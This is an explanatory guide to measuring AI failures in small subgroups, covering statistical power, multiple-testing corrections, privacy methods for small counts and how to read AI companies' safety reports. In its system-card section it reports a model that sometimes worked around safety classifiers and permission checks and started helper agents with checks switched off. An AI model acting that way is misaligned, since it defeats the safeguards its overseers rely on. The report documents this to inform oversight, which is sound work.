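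That doesn't show that the model has no failing groups, because 115 questions are very few. In a simulation of the same size, a real difference between two groups had to reach about 46 points before the method had an 80% chance of confirming it. A report should therefore give the failure rate from the fresh cases, the number of groups the software searched (which the significance test must allow for) and how large a gap the test could have missed.

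### Fifteen groups of chest X-rays

In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) tried the method on 223,228 chest X-rays with unusually detailed patient records. They trained a model to detect an enlarged heart on 80% of the images, used another 10% to find groups, and measured performance on the remaining 22,281.

The search was a simplified version of Domino, which sorted the images into 15 groups by fitting this formula:

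P(case) = Σⱼ πⱼ × P(z | j) × P(ŷ | j)^γ

Here πⱼ is group j's share of the images, z is an image's vector, ŷ is the heart model's own prediction and γ sets how much that prediction counts. The software looks for the groups that make the observed images and predictions most probable. It doesn't need the correct diagnosis, so a hospital could sort new patients into these groups before anyone knows whether they are ill.

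The researchers compared the results with 17 groups taken from the records, such as men, Black patients and people over 60:

| | 15 discovered groups | 17 recorded groups |
|---|---|---|
| Share with an enlarged heart | 8% to 61% | 10% to 24% |
| Accuracy | 61% to 92% | 80% to 95% |
| Recall | 10% to 98% | 39% to 60% |
| Groups with significantly different accuracy | 11 | 8 |
| Groups with significantly different recall | 7 | 6 |

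The discovered groups differ much more, but prevalence may explain most of the spread in accuracy. Over the whole test set, the model correctly cleared 94% of normal hearts and caught only 47% of enlarged ones, so its accuracy falls as more of a group is ill. If v is the share who are ill,

accuracy = v × recall + (1 − v) × (1 − false positive rate)

Even if every group had the same 47% recall and 6% false positive rate, accuracy would range from 90% in a group where 8% are ill to 65% in one where 61% are.

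Bissoto and colleagues reply that recall doesn't depend on prevalence, and that it varied widely too. But their software grouped the images partly by the model's predictions, which builds in some of that variation. In A5, the group with the lowest accuracy, the model flagged an enlarged heart in 98% of the patients who had one and 98% of those who didn't, so the group is largely a collection of flagged images. About 61% of those flags were right, roughly the same as in the whole test set.

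The opposite can happen in a group that the model mostly cleared. Group A0, which the study associates with men with a high body mass index (BMI), had a recall of 10%. Some of the sick patients the model recognised may have ended up in groups like A5, leaving A0 with mainly the ones it missed. A0 also contained only about 35 enlarged hearts, judging by the margin of error.

These problems affect the AUC less, although it also tends to fall when all the cases in a group have similar scores. It differed significantly in only one group, A5. A team that wants to publish recall for discovered groups would do better to group the images without using the model's predictions, consistent with the earlier rule to split by factors that precede the system's action.

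Bissoto and colleagues suggest sending patients with A0's characteristics to a doctor for manual review, but their figures give little support for this. Recall was 48% for men and 47% for patients with a BMI over 40, almost exactly the overall rate. The study gives no figure for men with a high BMI, so recall could still be low for that combination. A hospital would be safer flagging the images that the software assigns to A0 than flagging everyone with A0's characteristics.

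Other results are more encouraging. When the researchers added two artificial marks to the X-rays and trained a model that relied on them, the software separated all four combinations of marks without being told about either. In the real images, it found a group in which many patients had pacemakers, which the patient records did not list. Retraining the model to do better on that group raised its balanced accuracy (the average for sick and healthy patients) from 70.0% to 73.2% on images with pacemaker labels. There were only 200 such images, so the gain could be due to chance.

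Seven of the 15 descriptions include the word "unknown", even with records this detailed. The groups also depend on the network that supplies the vectors. A network trained on ordinary photographs produced no groups linked to lung disease, while one trained on biomedical images produced four. Two honest evaluators using different networks could publish different lists, so a report should name its network and use the same one each year.

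### Grouping conversations with language models

Chatbot conversations rarely come with useful labels, so they are an obvious target for this kind of search. Anthropic groups conversations for its usage reports, but mainly to show what people use its models for. *SWE-chat* (2026) also looks for problems, in prompts that programmers sent to coding agents. Software sorted 47.6% of the prompts into 20 topics and left the rest ungrouped. Users objected to the agent's work most often, at a rate of 74%, in the topics of designing user interfaces and fixing version-control metadata.

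In the metadata topic, 61% of the prompts came from one company's code repository. The agents may be bad at metadata tasks, or that project may be difficult or its programmers demanding. A company that reports failures by topic should therefore say how many customers each topic includes.

Grouping results by topic can still reveal more than grouping them by the usual demographic categories. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) compares language models' answers to high-stakes questions after different earlier conversations. The answers differed only slightly between demographic groups, and the differences mostly followed the topic of the earlier conversation, a pattern that a report broken down only by age and sex would miss.

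*FailureScope* (2026) groups 1,253 difficult test tasks mainly by which of 18 models fail on them, rather than by subject. This produced 25 groups. Most groups in the study combined tasks from several benchmarks, so a table with one row per benchmark would split them up. But the groups were only weakly separated, scoring 0.12 on a scale from −1 to 1. Because the tasks come from tests, the result doesn't show which groups would appear in real use.

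A company that groups only its error logs will find the topics with the most failures, which may simply be the most popular ones. To calculate each topic's failure rate, it also has to sort a sample of successful conversations into the same topics.

### Complaints and incident reports

People affected by a system can notice a failure before the company has a category for it. In September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a school bus that had stopped to let children off. A video of the incident led the US road safety regulator to open an investigation the next month. The Austin school district then reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses 19 times since the start of the school year, and in December Waymo issued a software recall.

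Waymo's failing group was trips past stopped school buses, and no table had a row for those trips. Crash rates could not have revealed the problem, because a car that passes a bus without hitting anyone doesn't count as a crash. The reports don't show where the problem was worst, because Austin's buses carry cameras, and a district without them could have had just as many cases and reported none.

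Most chatbot users never report a failure. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had an AI model assess 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. It classified 63% as containing a failure. Users gave no sign of a problem in 79% of those conversations, and their reactions made the failure clearly visible in only 12%. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can often test the answer. A company that relied on complaints would therefore notice programmers' problems more than those of, say, people who accept a wrong fact.

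The 79% probably overstates how often users stay silent, because most of the conversations contained only one user message and so gave the user no later turn to object. Among longer conversations, the share was 50%. A second AI model usually agreed with the first about what had failed, but this is stronger evidence that the judgments are consistent than that they are correct. When newer models answered 2,000 of the messages from the one-message conversations, the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%.

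Complaints can also point to the wrong group. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson wrote on Twitter that the Apple Card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, and others described similar experiences. New York's financial regulator examined records of nearly 400,000 applicants and reported in 2021 that it found no unlawful discrimination against women.

The regulator's method suits most complaints. A company can use them to define a possible failing group, then draw a random sample of that group's cases, whether or not anyone complained, and count the failures. It should leave the original complaints out of the sample, because they prompted the suspicion and would inflate the failure rate. The company should also check a random sample of cases from users who seldom complain, since it may never learn of their failures any other way.

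## Groups too small to measure or too small to publish

Some of the groups a company chooses to report on may contain very few cases. Their failure rates will be uncertain, and publishing them could reveal what happened to particular people. A privacy rule might allow a figure based on ten people, but comparing failure rates between groups can require several hundred.

### What a few cases can show

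Suppose a company checks 50 of its assistant's answers in Maltese and finds no failures. The true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%, the upper 95% confidence limit. If the failure rate is p, the chance of finding no failures in n answers is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n.

Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that nobody observed in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. It also works for subgroups, such as one age band in a drug trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. A report that prints 0% for 50 cases should add that the rate could be as high as 6%.

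The usual 95% interval for a failure rate is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which works badly in small groups. For one failure in 20 cases, it runs from −5% to 15%, and for no failures it has no width. The Wilson interval, which most statistical software offers, runs from about 1% to 24% for the same one failure in 20. In simulations of medical models, *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) found that the usual intervals were too narrow.

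These intervals estimate the system's underlying failure rate, which matters for future users. But if the company checked all 20 answers it gave in Maltese and found 6 wrong, those 6 failures are certain, even though the group is small.

Comparing two groups takes many more cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates p₁ and p₂, with a test at the 5% level, each group needs about

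n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call power.

| Failure rates to tell apart | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 5% and 20% | about 70 |
| 5% and 10% | about 430 |
| 2% and 4% | about 1,100 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |

The failure rate doubles in each of the last three rows, and the number of cases needed to detect the doubling rises as failures become rarer. A company with a very reliable system therefore needs more data to show that it is equally reliable for everyone. If the majority's 5% failure rate is already known precisely, about 200 cases from the small group are enough to detect a rate of 10%.

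For recall, only the cases the system should catch count towards the sample size. A hospital needs about 430 patients with sepsis in each of two groups to detect that a model misses 5% of sepsis cases in one group and 10% in the other. If 5% of stays involve sepsis, that is about 8,600 stays per group.

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out that some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. Suppose a hiring tool rejects 60% of all applicants, including all five from one small group. At the overall rate, all five would be rejected by chance 7.8% of the time, so even the worst possible result for the group is not significant at the 5% level.

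### When a test finds no difference

A company that tests a small group and finds no significant difference should not report that the system works equally well for everyone. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) show why in *KAISEN*. They created synthetic records for 16 diseases, with 12,000 patients each, and audited a prediction model by 15 attributes such as age, income and housing. For each attribute, they took the largest gap between any two groups in either recall or false positive rate.

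The average gap by age was 11 points, and it was not significant for any of the 16 diseases. But the smallest age group had only about 30 patients with the disease in question. Roy and colleagues calculated the smallest gap that the audit could reliably detect:

minimum detectable gap = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

Here n is the number of patients with the disease in the smallest group, and p is an assumed rate of 30%. For n = 30, the result is 33 points. The audit had little chance of detecting a gap of 11 points, so its failure to find one is not evidence that the model performed equally well at every age.

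For race and insurance combined, the smallest group had about three patients with the disease, and the formula gives 102 points, which is larger than any possible gap. These combinations also had the largest observed gap, at 70 points, but the researchers had not planned a significance test for them. An audit's least reliable figures can therefore be the ones that show the largest gaps.

The formula is better for planning a test than for dismissing a significant result. Gaps by neighbourhood deprivation averaged 54 points, below the calculated minimum of 67, but were significant for all 16 diseases. A gap below the minimum can still be significant because the minimum is the gap a test would detect 80% of the time. Since the patients were synthetic, the study tests the audit method and can't show how real models treat older people.

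The software in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) detected a planted gap of 15 points in about 9% of runs when the group had five members and in about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends calling a group "unresolved" when the test finds no gap but the sample is too small to rule one out. That label is more accurate than "no disparity found", which most readers would take as good news.

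### Testing many groups at once

Testing many groups creates the opposite risk of finding differences that don't exist. Suppose a platform tests each of 24 languages for an unusual error rate at the 5% significance level, and all 24 have the same true rate. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 24 languages, the threshold for each becomes 0.05/24, or about 0.2%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. But the stricter threshold also makes real differences harder to detect. Telling a 5% failure rate from 10% would take about 845 cases per language instead of 430.

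The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict. It allows some false alarms but limits them to an average of 5% of the languages it flags. It ranks the results by p-value, which is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the language were no different from the rest. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/24, the second smallest with twice that, the third with three times that, and so on. It then flags the language with the largest p-value that is within its limit, along with every language ranked before it.

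In this invented example, the other 19 p-values are all above 0.05:

| Language | p-value | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | No correction | Bonferroni | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.001 | 0.0021 | flagged | flagged | flagged |
| 2nd | 0.003 | 0.0042 | flagged | | flagged |
| 3rd | 0.005 | 0.0063 | flagged | | flagged |
| 4th | 0.008 | 0.0083 | flagged | | flagged |
| 5th | 0.030 | 0.0104 | flagged | | |

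Benjamini-Hochberg suits a company deciding which languages to investigate, because a false lead only means some extra checking. Bonferroni is better if a single flag could lead to a fine. Either way, the report should state how many groups the company tested, including those it left out of the published table.

### Why the gap between best and worst is too large

Many reports summarise a breakdown by the gap between the best and worst groups. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) showed that chance inflates this gap and five other common measures of how much groups differ. The best group is usually partly lucky and the worst partly unlucky, so the observed gap tends to be wider than the true one.

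Chance alone can produce large gaps in measured accuracy between small groups. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time for everyone, and a company divides 5,000 users into 100 groups of 50. The best and worst groups would differ by about 28 points. With five groups of 1,000, the gap would be only about 3 points. A company that compared its gap by language with its gap by age could wrongly conclude that language matters more, simply because its language groups are smaller and more numerous than its age groups.

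Lum and colleagues recommend measuring the variance between groups, because the part due to chance is easy to subtract:

corrected variance = observed variance of the group rates − average of their squared standard errors

In the example with 100 groups, both terms are about 0.0032, so the corrected variance is about zero. A negative result counts as zero.

The corrected figure also needs a margin of error, which is usually estimated with the bootstrap, a method that repeatedly draws new samples from the existing data. This resampling adds chance variation to that already in the data. In simulations where every group had the same true accuracy, the standard 95% intervals never contained the correct answer, even with the correction above. Intervals that corrected for both sources of variation contained it more than 99% of the time.

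The correction also changed the conclusion on real data. Lum and colleagues trained a model on American census records from 1994 to predict who earned more than $50,000. The uncorrected intervals indicated that the model's recall varied by race and by age, but the corrected intervals included zero. This doesn't prove that recall was equal across groups, because a sample with so few people in some groups could easily miss a real difference. The oldest age group made up just 0.1% of the test data, or about 15 people.

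A company that still wants to publish the best-to-worst gap can simulate the gap that chance alone would produce if every group's true rate equaled the overall rate, and show the two side by side.

### Borrowing information from similar groups

Instead of discarding a small group's result or taking it at face value, an evaluator can pull it towards the results for similar groups. This is called partial pooling. In its simplest form,

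estimate = w × the group's own rate + (1 − w) × the average rate of similar groups

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here τ is how much true rates typically vary between groups, σ² is the variance of a single case and n is the number of cases. The larger the group, the closer w is to 1 and the more weight its own data get.

Suppose a company finds 6 failures in 20 Maltese cases, or 30%, while similar languages average 10%. If true rates typically vary by 5 points between languages, τ² is 0.0025. For a failure rate of 10%, σ² is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so σ²/n is 0.0045. The weight on the Maltese rate is 0.0025/0.0070, or 0.36, and the pooled estimate is about 17%. With 120 failures in 400 cases, the weight would be 0.92 and the estimate about 28%.

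*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) extended this idea to many customers who test the same model on their own data. Each customer shares only its group averages and counts. SureMap uses these to estimate how much performance depends on sex, age and their combination, and how much to adjust each small group's result.

The researchers tested SureMap on an income prediction model trained on Californian census data, treating 50 other American states and territories as customers. They used a tenth of each customer's data to estimate error rates by race, sex and age, then compared the estimates with the rates in the full data. For a typical state, SureMap's estimates were about half as far off as the plain group averages, and they were worse in only two of the 50. In a second test, a speech recognition model transcribed recordings that the researchers had sorted into 20 artificial customers.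 SureMap's estimates were 2 to 3.5 times closer to the truth than the plain averages. Data from one other customer was enough to improve on methods that used only a single customer's data.

A hospital or employer with few cases could gain a lot from this if the vendor or a trusted body collects the summaries. But the study left out groups with fewer than 40 people in the full data, because it had no reliable true rate to compare the estimates with. So the evidence doesn't cover the smallest groups, which need help most.

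Partial pooling can also hide a real failure. If the true Maltese failure rate is 30%, the calculation above will give about 17% on average for samples of 20. A margin of error based on the same assumptions would run from about 9% to 25% and exclude the true rate. Khodak and colleagues warn that their method is biased towards smaller differences between groups and could make a model look fairer than it is. The risk is greatest when one group fails for a reason that doesn't affect the others. A report should therefore print the raw count, 6 of 20, beside the pooled estimate.

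### Hiding small counts

A breakdown can reveal private information even without names. If a report shows that an AI screening tool missed one cancer among the Black patients in a small town, neighbours may be able to work out who the patient was. The simplest protection is suppression, which means withholding any count below a minimum. Desfontaines (2026), in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, gives five as an example.

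Withholding one number is often not enough. In this invented table of missed cancers, the publisher has hidden North's count for group C, which is 3:

| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 14 | 9 | hidden | 26 |
| South | 11 | 12 | 8 | 31 |
| West | 10 | 7 | 6 | 23 |
| Total | 35 | 28 | 17 | 80 |

Anyone can recover the hidden count from the first row, because 26 − 14 − 9 = 3. The publisher must therefore hide a second count in that row, such as the 9 for group B. But the column for group C also reveals the hidden count, because 17 − 8 − 6 = 3. To prevent both calculations, the publisher can hide the counts for groups B and C in both North and South. A reader can then work out only that North's count for group C is between 0 and 11.

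To protect one small number, the publisher has now withheld four, three of which were large enough to publish. It could drop some of the totals instead, but readers need them to check the rest of the table. The publisher also has to consider its other reports. If it publishes cumulative counts for January to June and then for January to July, readers can subtract one from the other to get the count for July.

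A minimum count doesn't always protect people. If a report shows that a fraud detector flagged all 12 residents of a care home, anyone who knows a resident learns that the detector flagged that person.

Suppression can also make a good result look suspicious. If a report hides counts below five, it hides the failure count both for a group with 3 failures in 4,000 cases and for a group with 3 failures in 4. If the publisher can safely give the number of cases, readers can tell the two groups apart, since fewer than five failures in 4,000 cases means a failure rate of at most 0.1%.

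### Adding noise

The publisher can instead add a random number to each count. Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for how much randomness is needed. It requires that any published result be almost as likely without a given person's record as with it, so nobody can learn much about that person from the result. For a simple count, the publisher can use

published count = true count + Laplace noise of scale Δ/ε

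Laplace noise is equally likely to be positive or negative and is usually small. Its average magnitude is Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one person can change the count and ε sets the strength of the protection. A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy.

The noise doesn't depend on the size of the group, so it distorts small groups most. Suppose each person can add at most one failure to the count, and the number of cases is public:

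| | True failures | True rate | Typical error if ε = 1 | Typical error if ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large group | 5,000 of 50,000 | 10% | 0.002 points | 0.01 points |
| Small group | 4 of 40 | 10% | 2.5 points | 12.5 points |

Chance alone typically moves the small group's rate by about 4 points. At ε = 1 the added noise moves it by less than that, but at ε = 0.2 the noise makes the rate almost useless. The small group's published count can even be negative. If the publisher replaces every negative count with zero, small groups' failure rates will be too high on average.

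Extra breakdowns also reduce accuracy. If a company publishes failures by language, country, age, sex and device, each user appears in all five tables and the values of ε add up. To keep the total at 1, the company could use 0.2 for each table, which moves the small group from the fourth column above to the fifth. If one user could contribute ten failures, the counts would need ten times as much noise, so publishers often limit how many cases they count from each person.

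### What the US census shows about the choice

AI companies have published little evidence on how these methods affect their breakdowns, but the US census has used both kinds. The Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for 2020 after its own tests showed that outsiders could identify more than 52 million people in the 2010 data by linking it to commercial records (Georgetown Center for Children and Families, 2026, *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data*). The bureau added noise to the more detailed figures but not to the state population totals.

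In June 2026 the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) barred the bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from adding noise to the statistics they publish. The agencies must now prefer coarsening (merging groups, rounding or giving ranges) and may suppress figures only as a last resort.

Supporters of coarsening figures rather than adding noise have a reasonable argument. Census officials have publicly argued that noise is hard to explain and erodes trust, according to the North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026). The Data Foundation's *Department of Commerce’s Order on Disclosure Avoidance* adds that coarsening makes a figure less detailed but leaves it true, whereas noise changes it.

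However, the lost detail is mostly about small groups. The Census Bureau acknowledges in *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) that coarsening and suppression can reduce what it publishes, especially about small areas and populations. The Association of Public Data Users, which opposes the order, gives examples in *Explaining Department Administrative Order* (2026). Even county-level figures may be hard to publish for the 33 Kansas counties with fewer than 4,000 inhabitants. School planners who need the number of children of each age might get only counts for five-year or ten-year age bands.

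Desfontaines, a privacy researcher, argues that the bureau chose differential privacy in 2020 because it kept the data more useful than the other methods that prevented people from reconstructing records. The resulting figures were still less accurate than those from 2010. The bureau's earlier method, swapping details between households, had also altered the data, but users could see the inaccuracy less clearly.

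Whether a deployment report should merge small groups or add noise to their figures depends on the size of the groups and what readers need to find. A noisy figure can show a failure that affects only one group if that group has several hundred cases, while a merged figure can't. The publisher can also state how large the noise usually is. For a group of 40, both methods may leave nothing useful to publish.

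### What to do with a small group

A company with a group that is too small to measure or publish has six main options, and can combine them:

1. Collect more cases, if the group can supply them. The company can check a larger share of the small group's cases than of everyone else's. The eventual figure will be more reliable, but until then readers can't see any failures that are happening.
2. Combine several periods, if the system and the group's use of it are fairly stable. This hides recent changes.
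3. Merge groups that are likely to fail for the same reason, such as languages with little training text. This hides differences between them.
4. Publish the rate with an interval, if the figure is uncertain but doesn't identify anyone. This hides the least, but readers tend to quote the middle of the interval and forget its width. Printing "6 of 20" before "30%" makes the uncertainty harder to miss.
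5. Give the figure only to a regulator, if publishing it could identify people. This hides it from customers, researchers and the group itself, who then depend on the regulator to notice a problem. The public report should state that the figure exists and who has it.
6. State that the company could not assess the group, and give the number of cases and the smallest gap it could have detected. This leaves the failure rate unknown, so the company should look for other evidence. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* suggests examining how the system makes decisions, which features it uses and what the organisation's documented practices are. For Maltese, that could mean finding out how much Maltese text the developers used in training and whether any reviewer can read the language.

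## Reading AI companies' reports on their own models

For the largest AI companies, a group of users is seldom too small to report on. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025), so a problem that affects one user in 10,000 affects more than 80,000 people a week. A company of that size could break its figures down into quite small groups, but most of what AI companies publish about harm is still a single figure for all users.

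They publish four main kinds of document:

| Document | What it can show | Units usually given | Units usually missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | How a model did in tests before release | Model, type of request, product | Language, type of user |
| Usage report | What people use the model for | Topic, task, sometimes country | Whether the answers were right |
| Misuse report | How particular people abused the model | The case | Number of attempts, share caught |
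| Figures on harm in real use | How often a warning sign appears | All users in a week, all messages | Age, country, language, amount of use |

Only the last is a deployment report on harm, and it is the rarest.

### What a system card measures

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two versions of one model that differ only in their safeguards. In one test, Anthropic sent the model single requests that clearly broke its rules and counted how often the reply gave no harmful help. The requests covered 16 policy areas and seven languages. Anthropic ran the test on claude.ai, its consumer product, and on the API, which other companies build on. On claude.ai the model also gets a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from Anthropic.

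| Model | Harmless replies, API without a system prompt | Harmless replies, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% |

Fable 5.1 did worse than the earlier Opus 5 on the API and better on claude.ai, so a single rate for both products could have favoured either model. On these figures, Opus 5 does better overall if more than about 37% of harmful requests come through the API. Anthropic reports the two products separately, so customers can look up the results for the one they use. The test left out extra safeguards that Anthropic uses in production, such as real-time monitoring, so neither set of results shows how often the models fail in real use.

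The policy areas have no such columns. Anthropic gives only the total for this test and says that most of the gap between the two models on the API came from requests about illegal drugs. The total gap is 1.67 points. If each of the 16 areas had the same number of requests and drugs accounted for more than half of the gap, Fable 5.1 was at least 13 points worse than Opus 5 on drugs. Anthropic adds that its graders were deliberately strict, and that many of the failed replies discouraged drug use but gave too much practical detail.

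The card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, shows a similar pattern. The model's overall rate was 97.84%, but it failed on more than a quarter of the requests about illegal drugs.

Some areas do get their own figures. For child safety, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless reply to 99.90% of single requests on the API. It behaved appropriately throughout only 84% of longer API conversations, in which a simulated user gradually pushed towards something harmful. On claude.ai, the figure for longer conversations was 100%. The longer conversations use different scenarios and a different marking scheme, so the drop from 99.90% to 84% doesn't measure the effect of length alone. Still, a business building a chat service on the API should look at the 84% figure and add its own instructions, as Anthropic advises.

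The same card contains one figure from real use, which comes from Anthropic's monitoring of how its own staff used the model. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks or, in very rare cases, started helper agents with the checks switched off. A completion is one response from the model, and an agent may produce hundreds of them during a task. If a typical task took 200 completions and every incident fell in a different task, a rate of 0.01% of completions would be 2% of tasks. Someone deciding whether to leave an agent unattended overnight needs the rate per task.

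### Harmful requests by language

In August 2025, Anthropic ran the harmful-request tests for Claude Opus 4.1 in English only, according to its *Claude 4.1 System Card*. By the time of Mythos Preview, it was testing in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, and found minimal differences between them. For Fable 5.1, it tested in the same seven languages and reported one combined rate.

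If the requests were split evenly between the languages, the failure rate in one language could be as high as 37% on the API, where the overall rate is 5.33%. On claude.ai, it could be no higher than about 3%. The earlier finding of minimal differences makes very uneven rates unlikely, but the model is new, and Anthropic acknowledges in the card that the quality of its output varies by language.

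The list of languages is a bigger limitation. It leaves out Spanish, Portuguese, Bengali, Indonesian, Swahili and many others, and includes only two of the 24 languages for which European law requires the largest platforms to report.

Google's November 2025 card for Gemini 3 Pro has one row for "multilingual safety" and gives only the change from the previous model. It doesn't give the failure rate or name the languages Google tested. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave much more detail in the supplement to its paper on the R1 model, published in *Nature* in September 2025. It translated its safety questions into 50 languages and showed a score for each. The set had 9,330 questions, or fewer than 200 per language on average, so a typical score could be off by about five points in either direction. That is precise enough to find a language in which the safeguards fail badly, but not to rank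 the languages.

Outside tests help fill the gap. In June 2025, a group of government AI safety institutes led by Singapore published tests of two open models in ten languages. These included Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu, which aren't on Anthropic's list. On average, the models' safeguards were slightly weaker in languages other than English. The institutes didn't test Claude, so their results are a reason to check those languages but don't show how Claude would do in them.

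### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) contains the best-known figures on possible harm from a chatbot in real use. It gives two rates for each of three problems. The last column multiplies the rate per user by 800 million weekly users, a number OpenAI's post does not give.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
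|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The three groups overlap, so their sizes can't simply be added together.

These rates measure the share of users who show signs of distress, whatever ChatGPT replied. They don't measure how often ChatGPT failed or show that it caused the distress. ChatGPT has so many users that some will be in crisis in any week. To judge the product, a reader would need to know how many of these people got a harmful reply.

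The share of messages is lower than the share of users because people in distress also send ordinary messages. The two are related by

share of messages = share of users × (messages with signs per affected user ÷ messages per average user)

OpenAI's September 2025 study *How People Use ChatGPT* counted 18 billion messages a week from 700 million users, or about 26 each. At that rate, a person with possible signs of psychosis or mania sent, on average, about four messages showing those signs in the week. This estimate is very rough because the 0.01% figure is rounded, and the true number could be anywhere from two to six.

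The same calculation doesn't work for suicide, because OpenAI used different definitions for the two rates. It counted users only if they showed explicit signs of planning or intent, but it counted messages with explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Someone who only hinted at suicidal thoughts could therefore add to the 0.05% of messages without being counted in the 0.15% of users.

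The choice of a one-week period matters even more. If the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, the share over a year would also be 0.15%. If they were different people every week, it would be almost 8%, or about 62 million people, assuming the same 800 million used ChatGPT all year. In a US government survey for 2023, 1.4% of adults had made a suicide plan in the past year. That is well inside the range, so we can't tell from OpenAI's figure whether its users are more or less at risk than other people. Counting how many affected users reappear from one week to the next would narrow the range considerably.

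### A large improvement from an unknown starting point

OpenAI announced the figures together with an update to GPT-5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. It reported the improvement in three ways:

| Problem | Fall in bad replies, live traffic | Bad replies on a hard automated test | Fall in bad replies, judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | from 73% to 8% | 39% |
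| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | from 23% to 9% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | from 50% to 3% | 42% |

A bad reply here is one that doesn't fully meet OpenAI's guidelines, or that clinicians judged undesirable. The baselines also differ. Clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, while the baseline in the other columns is an earlier version of GPT-5.

OpenAI doesn't give the rate of bad replies in live traffic before or after the update. A 65% fall could be from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. If ChatGPT users sent about 10 million messages a week with signs of suicidal thoughts, as the 0.05% figure implies, the new model would give roughly 360,000 bad replies a week at a 3.5% rate or 36,000 at 0.35%.

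The 9% from the automated test doesn't fill the gap. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built its new tests for psychosis, mania and emotional reliance around cases its existing models handled badly, so the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. OpenAI gives the same warning about the suicide test. A regulator can use these tests to compare two models on difficult conversations, but not to work out how many people got a bad reply in a given week.

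### The splits OpenAI left out

OpenAI gave no breakdown by age, country, language or amount of use, and its totals set only loose limits on the rates within these groups. Overall, 0.15% of users showed signs of suicidal planning, so the rate could be as high as 3% in an age group that makes up 5% of users, 15% among the heaviest 1% of users, and 100% in a language group that makes up 0.1% of users.

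Amount of use matters especially because a model's safeguards may weaken as a conversation goes on. OpenAI acknowledged that long conversations had been particularly challenging. It built a test of difficult long conversations and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable on it. It didn't publish what share of the people showing signs of distress were in such conversations, or how well the model responded to those people.

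OpenAI cautioned that these conversations are so rare that small differences in method can change the result a lot. It also warned that its estimates might change materially as its definitions and user population changed, and that later measurements might not be comparable with these. As with Snapchat's notices, publishing one period's figures under both methods would let readers compare them.

Steven Adler, who used to lead product safety work at OpenAI, objected in the *New York Times* the next day that the company had published no earlier rates for comparison. Without them, outsiders could not tell whether the problem was growing. Tech Policy Press' *How Collaboration Can Enable Action on AI and Mental Health* argues that AI labs mostly work on these conversations in isolation, so some fail to adopt solutions that others have found. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026)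 describes a field without shared standards or clinical validation. If two companies define suicidal intent differently, a lower rate at one is weak evidence that its product is safer.

### What people use chatbots for, and where

Companies publish much more about ordinary use. Anthropic groups conversations using Clio, a tool that Alex Tamkin and colleagues at the company described in December 2024. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out personal details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a language model names the groups and arranges them from broad topics to narrow ones. Clio discards groups with too few conversations or users, and checks the remaining descriptions for anything that could identify a person.

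Anthropic's Economic Index uses this approach to study work. It matches conversations to the US Department of Labor's list of job tasks, and since September 2025 it has given results by country and by US state. To compare places, it divides each one's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population. A result of 2 means people there use Claude twice as much as the size of their working-age population would predict.

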